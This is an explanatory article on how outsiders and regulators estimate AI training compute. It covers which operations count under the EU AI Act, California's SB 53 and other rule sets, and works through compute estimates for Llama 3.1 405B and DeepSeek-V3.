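# Uncertainty in the compute estimates behind AI forecasts and legal thresholds

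## Why forecasts and laws depend on compute estimates

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters of AI progress rely on it because developers who used more of it have generally produced better models. Legislators use it as a convenient first filter because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the finished model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than a stated number of operations. But the companies with the strongest models seldom publish their training compute or the details needed to calculate it. Outsiders therefore estimate it, along with the world's stock of AI chips and the rate at which better methods reduce the compute a model needs.

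### Operations and speeds

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Chip makers quote FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has covered. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

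In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so half a million chip-weeks come to roughly 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

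### How developers train a model

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts the next token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a predictor "on a very large corpus of data". Researchers call the prediction error the loss, and perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale.

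Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces several attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants at this stage. The stage used to take little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on it for its model R1-Zero, 3.75% of what pretraining had taken. The paper also reports a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Ten times DeepSeek's share would be more than a third of pretraining, too much for an estimator to ignore.

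### Why more compute has tended to give better models

The case for caring about compute rests on scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's loss to the resources used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if the developer picks a sensible model size for the budget, loss is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of only 11%. The pattern was attractive because it held across eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute, so a developer could predict the loss of a large run from a series of small ones.

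A model's quality also depends on how the developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had favoured putting most of any increase into size. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Two models with identical training compute can therefore differ a good deal in quality, and compute predicts quality only among developers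 who use similar training recipes.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, and the laws above cover only pretraining. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on figures OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses despite being almost three years apart. The commentary infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. This inference depends on a small test set, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact. However, independent evidence supports the inference. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly downloadable reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, and found that their scores still rose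 about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%).

Reinforcement learning has differently shaped scaling curves from pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves, in which gains start slowly, speed up and then level off at a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the method. In one of their comparisons, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from a 52% pass rate to 61%. Most of these experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, so the shape of the curves at the scale of a leading company's run is unknown. A FLOP of reinforcement learning probably adds a different amount of ability than a FLOP of pretraining, but both count equally toward total compute.

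### Three inputs, and one example

Forecasters work with three quantities: training compute, the chip stock and algorithmic efficiency. The chip stock is the AI chips installed and working at a given date, which analysts often state in H100-equivalents, multiples of the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance than at some earlier date. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods.

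Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each as fast as an A100, and gives all of them to one training run for 90 days. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so suppose the chips average 40% of it. Then:

100,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A forecaster wants to compare this run with the models of 18 months earlier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. Over 18 months that is a factor of four, which brings the run's effective compute to about 3.9 × 10^26. If the forecaster believes that some ability will appear at ten times that level, they can estimate the date from growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and doubling every nine months is about 2.5-fold a year. Together they make effective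 compute grow roughly 12.5-fold a year, which puts the ability about eleven months away. This forecast is limited by the chip stock, since nobody can keep up fivefold growth without buying or renting the chips.

A regulator with a threshold of 10^26 needs only the first result, 9.7 × 10^25, which puts the model just under the threshold. The fourfold gain in efficiency doesn't affect this. Heim and Koessler concede that effective compute would be a better guide to risk, but defend the plain count because it is far easier to measure. That defence weakens as efficiency accounts for more of AI progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objects that laws on advanced models largely assume that AI becomes more capable through scaling up pretraining, just as companies are turning to other methods.

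### Why outsiders have to infer the numbers

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues were able to publish a table of the parameters and training tokens of GPT-3, LaMDA and other teams' large models, which readers could use to calculate each model's training FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and for that model *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

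The reason is competition. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Pachocki acknowledged that they would give rivals a clearer view of the company's position. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency". Even invited inspectors face limits on what they can pass on. In 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

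Even when AI companies disclose some information, outsiders still have to infer a lot, and much estimation of compute relies on incomplete public evidence of varying quality. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs or better methods could have caused this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, tries to work out the cause from public information: a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman about two years of research coming together in one model, the five or six months between two models, and the usual outside guess that the largest runs last three to four months. gw proposes that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of research and then scaled up in steps. This explanation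 is plausible, but gw does not claim to be sure of it.

### Who makes the estimates and who relies on them

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, is the main source of compute estimates. Its public database covers more than 3,700 models, and separate datasets cover chip sales, chip ownership and the leading developers' compute use. It studies data centres using satellite images and building permits. Commercial chip analysts such as SemiAnalysis supply much of the hardware detail that others repeat. Academics also contribute, often by extending the data into projections, as do forecasters and individuals such as Ivanov and gw, who publish on forums and blogs.

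Epoch AI lists the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and the UK government among those who cite its work. Regulators need compute estimates for planning as well as enforcement. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that a government that underestimates how many models will cross its threshold may lack the staff to apply its own rules. Courts could use the estimates too, since *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a judge might treat high training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable. Many of these users start from the same Epoch AI figures, so two of them may agree only because they relied on the same estimate.

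### How to read the errors

Errors in compute estimates are stated as ratios. If an estimate of 10^26 FLOP is accurate within a factor of 3, the true figure lies between 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, and for a factor of 10 it is a hundred times the bottom. Researchers often express these errors in orders of magnitude. A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude, since the square root of ten is 3.16. Epoch AI's loosest confidence label allows an error of one and a half orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30, in either direction.

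These ranges are usually 90% intervals, meaning the estimator expects the true value to fall inside the range nine times out of ten. One miss therefore doesn't prove the work was bad, but a long run of estimates in which a third of the true values fell outside would.

The errors take this form because the estimates are products. In the example above, no outsider would know that the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, and that range alone moves the total from 7.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, from below the regulator's threshold to above it. If the number of chips, the length of the run and the average speed are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, three errors in the same direction could put the total off by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the combined factor is about 2 (the square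 of its logarithm is the sum of the squares of the three factors' logarithms). Effective compute also depends on algorithmic efficiency. If that is known only to within a factor of 3, the same rule gives a combined factor of about 3.7, so the forecaster's figure is nearly twice as uncertain as the regulator's for the same model.

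## Deciding which operations count as training compute

Two people with complete records of the same training run can report different compute totals because they count different things. For example, they may disagree about whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two, or about how much to include of the compute used to generate the training data, run failed attempts and train the older models that the new one builds on. A few of these choices barely affect the total, but one can change it more than thirtyfold.

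Five sets of rules cover most of the questions about what to count. Epoch AI applies its own rules to its public database. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published its recommendations in an *Issue Brief* (2024). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has a two-sentence definition, reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), by Erben, Negele and colleagues, proposes a fifth set to the Commission's research arm. Heim, who wrote the earlier paper on thresholds with Koessler, also co-wrote this one.

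### What one operation is

Training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products to a running sum. Chips can do both steps in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, and some researchers count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, because chip makers usually state speeds that way. The choice changes every total by a factor of two. Training Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the pair counts as two operations, or 1.9 × 10^25 if it counts as one.

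The Commission's formulas imply that a multiply-add is two operations, since they start from chip makers' peak speeds or from six operations per parameter per token. California's SB 53 refers only to "integer or floating-point operations". A developer with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on the usual count could therefore count each multiply-add as one and claim 7.5 × 10^25, which is under the law's threshold of 10^26. That would go against the convention in chip specifications, but the definition does not rule it out.

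A chip typically performs about twice as many operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in a 16-bit format such as BF16. None of the five bodies gives an FP8 operation less weight, and all but California state that format makes no difference to the count. The Frontier Model Forum argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues add that a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers with the same FLOP count. Because FP8 operations count in full, a developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 reaches a legal threshold in about half the chip-time.

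An outsider estimating training compute also has to guess the number format. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a small language model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. With FP8 at the same utilisation, it would be about 1.3 × 10^24. The gap can be wider for older hardware. MedBERT's developers trained their model for a week on one V100, an earlier Nvidia chip, but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised tensor cores. Epoch AI puts the resulting ambiguity at a factor of four.

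Equal counting is harder to apply to BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with operations on 1-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, and suggest about 0.16 per parameter per token instead of six. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, which is hard to reconcile with their own rule that every operation counts the same. Their adjustment would reduce the count for a 10^26-operation run to about 2.7 × 10^24.

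An estimate can also include or exclude work repeated within a run. Training on a token takes a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results that developers often discard after the forward pass to save memory and then calculate again. The forward pass accounts for about two of the six operations per parameter, so repeating all of it once raises the total by about a third. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both leave recomputation out because it saves memory without improving the model. A developer who estimates compute from chip activity may include it without noticing.

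### Training after pretraining

Until recently it made little difference whether a total included the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues put the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, at about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pretraining compute. Reasoning models changed this. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at one-fifth of pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%, which is probably more reliable because their estimate compares chip-hours and needs fewer assumptions. The two estimates differ about fivefold even though DeepSeek is an unusually open developer.

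The same Epoch AI article estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase is enough for it to roughly match pretraining. Growth that fast cannot last once reasoning training uses a large share of a company's chips, but by the time the two are equal, a total that counted only pretraining would miss about half of the compute.

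The European Commission and California both count the training stages after pretraining. The Frontier Model Forum has no explicit rule on them. Epoch AI describes its estimates as a simple sum of pretraining and post-training compute, but its database guide puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so a figure from the main column may leave it out.

Within a reinforcement learning stage, a compute total could include the forward passes that generate the model's attempts, or only the training on those attempts. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, because they depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only parameter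 updates would have included 0.2% of the compute.

The Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, for which the guide figure is 10^23. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch regards phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.

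The European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Suppose the generating model is the same size as the one being trained. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 takes 60. The Commission's total is 260 units, more than four times the compute for training alone.

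Erben and colleagues recommended against counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that developers can reuse synthetic text to train any model, just like text that people wrote, and that an auditor would struggle to identify it in a dataset or tell which model produced it. They concede that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which probably left the Commission little room to adopt their recommendation. Epoch AI also leaves synthetic data out.

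In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting the teacher's training would multiply DistilBERT's total by about 34, the largest effect of any choice here. None of the five bodies explicitly counts it, and the European Commission expressly excludes it, along with the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's forward passes but not its training.

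### Abandoned runs and experiments

If a developer scraps a pretraining run halfway and starts again, the chips do 1.5 times the work that went into the final model. A company that uses four chip-hours on experiments for every one on the final run does five times the work of the final run alone. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches because nothing from them goes directly into the finished model, and Erben and colleagues agree. The European Commission excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research into better training methods. SB 53 has no rule on the subject, although its phrase "the original training run" suggests a single run.

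None of the five specifically covers a run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy. If a 90-day run loses ten days of work and repeats them, the chips run for 100 days, and an estimate based on hardware will be about 11% higher than one based on tokens.

### Reused models and continued training

Developers often start from existing weights (the parameters of an earlier model) and train further. The European Commission keeps one compute total for each model, which starts with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same company does to the model afterwards. The Commission's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) would have treated a large enough modification as a new model, with a threshold of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the most advanced models.

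When another company does the further training, it normally becomes responsible for the resulting model only if it used more than a third of the original compute. If the developer of an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the model crosses the EU threshold. If an unconnected company does the same training, it has used 31% of the original compute and has no duty as a provider, even though the two models could have identical weights.

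On a literal reading, SB 53 has a similar gap. Its definition of a frontier model counts compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But its definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's 1.2 × 10^26-operation model would have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

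Combining several models causes the widest disagreement in this group. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its weights for each token). They would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models mostly pools abilities they already have. The Commission would count 10^26 because it includes the compute behind all the combined weights. Epoch AI would get the same total because it includes pretrained models used as components, and the Frontier Model Forum would too, provided the developer trained the parts together afterwards. In other cases, such as models merged into a single set of weights, Erben and colleagues also add up the compute spent on each, counting any shared starting model once.

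### The five sets of rules compared

| Choice | Epoch AI | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | Two | Two, by its formulas | Not stated | Not stated | Two, by their formulas |
| Number format | No adjustment | No adjustment | No adjustment | Not stated | No adjustment |
| Recomputation | Not stated | Out | Out | Not stated | Not stated |
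| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In, sometimes in a separate column | In | Not stated | In | In |
| Private synthetic data | Out | In, with discarded samples | Not stated | Not stated | Out |
| Training the teacher | Out | Out | Not stated | Not stated | Out |
| Abandoned runs, experiments | Not stated | Out | Out | Not stated | Out |
| Several models combined | Sum | Sum | Sum, if trained together | Not stated | Largest only for a mixture-of-experts, otherwise sum |

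The Commission's total will normally be at least as high as any of the others, because it is the only one that clearly includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, it is also higher than Erben and colleagues' total, and higher than the Forum's if the components were never trained together. California's total could be higher than the Commission's only if "trained" were read to include recomputation or abandoned runs.

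Differences among the other four are smaller. California's total is higher than the one in Epoch AI's main column when Epoch AI lists fine-tuning in a separate column, and higher than the Forum's if the Forum's rules, which don't mention later stages, exclude them. Epoch AI's total is higher than the Forum's for models assembled from parts that never trained together. Erben and colleagues usually get the lowest total. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, they count only the largest component, while Epoch AI would add the components up, and so would the Forum if they had been trained together. Erben and colleagues also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, and California's rules have no such exemption. But if a developer reads the Forum's or California's rules as covering only parameter updates, Erben and colleagues'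 total will be higher for any model with a lot of reinforcement learning, because they also count the compute used to generate the model's attempts.

### Broad or narrow counting

The main argument for a broad count is that a legal threshold gives developers a reason to move compute into operations the rule excludes. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe a developer who has a model just below a threshold and continues training it on general data, using a further amount of compute that is also below the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not make clear whether the two amounts should be added together. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because they find a statistically significant gain of about 2% in general performance when fine-tuning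 uses at least 14.4%. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

One proposal is for regulators to allow for compute savings of up to about ten times from distillation and other reuse. This goes further than broad counting, because a student trained with 10^25 FLOP could count as a 10^26 model even though nobody had used that much compute on it. The adjusted figure is closer to an estimate of effective compute, and it brings back the measurement problems that made legislators prefer a plain count.

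The case for narrow counting is partly practical. A developer who buys text from a closed model doesn't know how large that model is, so it can't calculate the compute used in the forward passes. Erben and colleagues worry about a rule that treats companies differently depending on whether they make or buy synthetic data. They also see no reliable way to determine how much of a teacher model's compute improved the student's training data.

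Defenders of narrow counting also claim that it tracks capability more closely. This is true for merged models and abandoned runs, where the extra compute adds little or nothing to the finished model, but false for distillation, where much of the student's ability comes from a teacher whose compute isn't counted. A plain sum, broad or narrow, also ignores that some stages improve a model more per unit of compute than others. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which probably had GPT-4o as its base and used less than 10% extra compute for reasoning training. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, though part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer.

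The better test is probably whether a developer could substitute the excluded compute for compute that counts. Developers could do this with synthetic data, reinforcement learning attempts and distillation, so excluding them creates a loophole. They could not do it with abandoned runs, because scrapping more runs doesn't make a model stronger. By this test the Commission's rules are roughly right, except that they exclude teacher models. That omission matters more when the teacher is just below the threshold, since a teacher above it is itself subject to the law.

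### One model, six totals

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes another fifth of that, the share Epoch AI gives for R1-Zero. A larger in-house model also writes private training text, which uses a quarter as much compute as pretraining, as with phi-4. The developer had abandoned an earlier pretraining run halfway. The in-house model, which also served as the teacher, took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

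| What the count includes | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, with each multiply-add as one operation | 3.75 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining, with each multiply-add as two | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Also reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Also private synthetic data | 1.09 × 10^25 |
| Also the abandoned half-run | 1.46 × 10^25 |
| Also the teacher's training | 1.05 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI would record 9.0 × 10^24 operations, or 7.5 × 10^24 in its main column if it classified the reinforcement learning as fine-tuning. California's definition also gives 9.0 × 10^24. Under Erben and colleagues' proposal, the developer could report 7.5 × 10^24, leaving out the reinforcement learning because it is only 17% of the total. The Commission's method gives 1.09 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25. The model would exceed California's threshold only if the count included the teacher model's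 training compute. If the developer then published its synthetic text, the Commission's total would fall to 9.0 × 10^24, under the EU threshold, although the model would be unchanged.

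## Estimating a model's compute from published or leaked details

Once an estimator has decided which operations to count, there are two ways to estimate the total. One multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training text, and the other multiplies the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. Epoch AI prefers the first method when it can use it, because the second usually requires a guess about how much of the chips' peak speed the developer achieved. When a developer publishes enough details for both, an outsider can use one to check the other.

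### Counting operations

The formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token, which in an ordinary "dense" model means all of them. Training tokens include repeats, so training on a dataset of one trillion tokens twice counts as two trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Nearly every parameter is a weight on a connection in the network. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass calculates how the error would change if the weight changed, and how it would change if the incoming number changed, which the previous layer needs for its own corrections. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition per weight, bringing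 the total to six. Updating the weights adds almost nothing because it happens once per batch, and late in the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a batch held 16 million tokens.

The formula overestimates compute when the parameter count includes embeddings, the table in which a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, because a lookup needs no multiplication. The error was significant for small early models. Epoch AI calculated the compute for the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying six by all 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% higher. About 62 million of those parameters were embeddings, and without them the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18. In Llama 3.1 405B, the table is about 0.5% of the parameters, so the correction is negligible.

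The formula also leaves out part of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same sequence. The usual correction, given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), adds 12 × layers × width × sequence length FLOP per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of its pretraining on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The correction therefore adds 2.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token to the formula's 2.43 × 10^12, an increase of 8%. The correction is proportionally larger for small models trained on long sequences. For the model of about 8 billion parameters in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), also trained on 8,192-token sequences, attention is 22% of the total.

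### Multiplying chips by time and speed

The hardware formula is:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Developers often report the first two terms as a single figure in chip-hours. The peak speed comes from the chip maker's documents and depends on the number format. Utilisation is the number of operations the model required divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. It is below 100% mainly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other.

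Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model. One version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, meaning 2,500 days on a single V100 chip or the equivalent spread over many chips. OpenAI did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16, a 16-bit format, which a major company would probably have used in 2020, and this gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. It then assumed 30% utilisation:

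2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's usual range, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. Not knowing the utilisation is therefore enough to make the highest estimate about 1.7 times the lowest.

The two formulas are not independent when the hardware formula uses a developer's reported utilisation. Developers normally calculate utilisation by counting the model's operations with the first formula and dividing by the hardware's peak, so putting their figure into the hardware formula only recovers their own count. The useful check is to compare an operation count with raw chip-hours.

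### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, all active, and 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens. The count is therefore

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the 3.8 × 10^25 in the same paper.

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, so the chips could have done 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. Dividing the FLOP count by that maximum gives a utilisation of 35%.

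Meta measured utilisation of 38% to 43% while the run was going. The implied figure is lower partly because the run was doing useful work for only a little over 90% of the elapsed time, with 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. That would reduce a measured 41% to about 37%. A last stage of pretraining on longer sequences also took about 800 billion tokens. If those came on top of the 15.6 trillion, as the paper's wording suggests, the compute estimate rises to 4.0 × 10^25 operations and the implied utilisation to 36%. Some of the chip-hours may also have been used for later training.

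An outsider with only the chip-hours and Epoch AI's usual range would have estimated the model's compute at between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The published figure is near the bottom of that range.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its active parameters are far fewer than its total. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active, and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. Using the active parameters:

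6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would place DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1 405B. Total parameter count is a poor predictor of training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) applied the same formula to a set of open models and got 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B. That model has about 1% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters but used half as much compute, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

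The mistake is clear from the chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in BF16. The chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The inflated count would therefore require an impossible 630% utilisation, while the correct count implies 35%, the same as Llama 3.1 405B.

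Two other estimates are close to 3.3 × 10^24. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in DeepSeek's own paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, estimated that training the model took about 250 billion FLOP per token, where the formula gives 222 billion. Attention probably accounts for some of the difference. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, their estimate implies a total of 3.7 × 10^24. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all the model's training. The highest of the three estimates is less than 30% above the lowest, and outside estimates are rarely much more precise than that.

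Errors from the number format are harder to avoid here. DeepSeek trained largely in FP8, and NVIDIA lists the H100's FP8 peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the BF16 figure. An estimator who knew the format, looked up that peak and assumed 40% utilisation would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 times the count, because DeepSeek reached only 17% of the FP8 peak.

Halving the number of bits seldom doubles the speed of a real run. In NVIDIA's tests on 2,304 H100s, switching Llama 3.1 405B from BF16 to FP8 raised throughput by 58%, while utilisation, measured against each format's peak, fell from 54% to 43%. DeepSeek also kept part of the arithmetic in BF16 and had slower links between its chips. Engineers therefore often express utilisation as a share of the BF16 peak, whatever the format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does so even for 4-bit training, and describes the result as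 a measure of effective throughput. An estimate that uses a published utilisation figure has to use the same peak that the figure was measured against.

### How much utilisation varies

NVIDIA's 54% and Meta's 35% utilization figures are for the same model on the same type of chip. NVIDIA timed the last of 50 training steps, using synthetic data and a seventh of Meta's peak number of chips. Meta's figure covers months of training, including crashes. Applying NVIDIA's figure to Meta's chip-hours would give 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 56% too high.

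Several recent reports list utilization rates below Epoch AI's usual range. For the language model Beam, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, 18% including the slow periods after restarts, and 13.7% for a later stage on longer sequences. Assuming 40% for the pretraining run instead of 18% would more than double the compute estimate.

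Utilisation also varies with model size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models, all trained on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, used about an eighth of the available speed. Utilisation reached about 50% for the mid-sized models and dropped again at 6 billion parameters.

Reported figures also vary somewhat with what developers count. *Innata-0* (2026) reports 25% for training a video model if only the part that was learning is counted, and 31% if a fixed component that processes the video during training is also counted.

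A utilisation range of 30% to 50% therefore suits large runs by experienced teams but is a poor default for anyone else. Runs outside this range usually fall below it, because going far above 50% is very hard at scale and many problems can reduce utilisation to 15%. A hardware estimate with a guessed utilisation is thus more likely to be too high than too low.

### GPT-4 from second-hand reports

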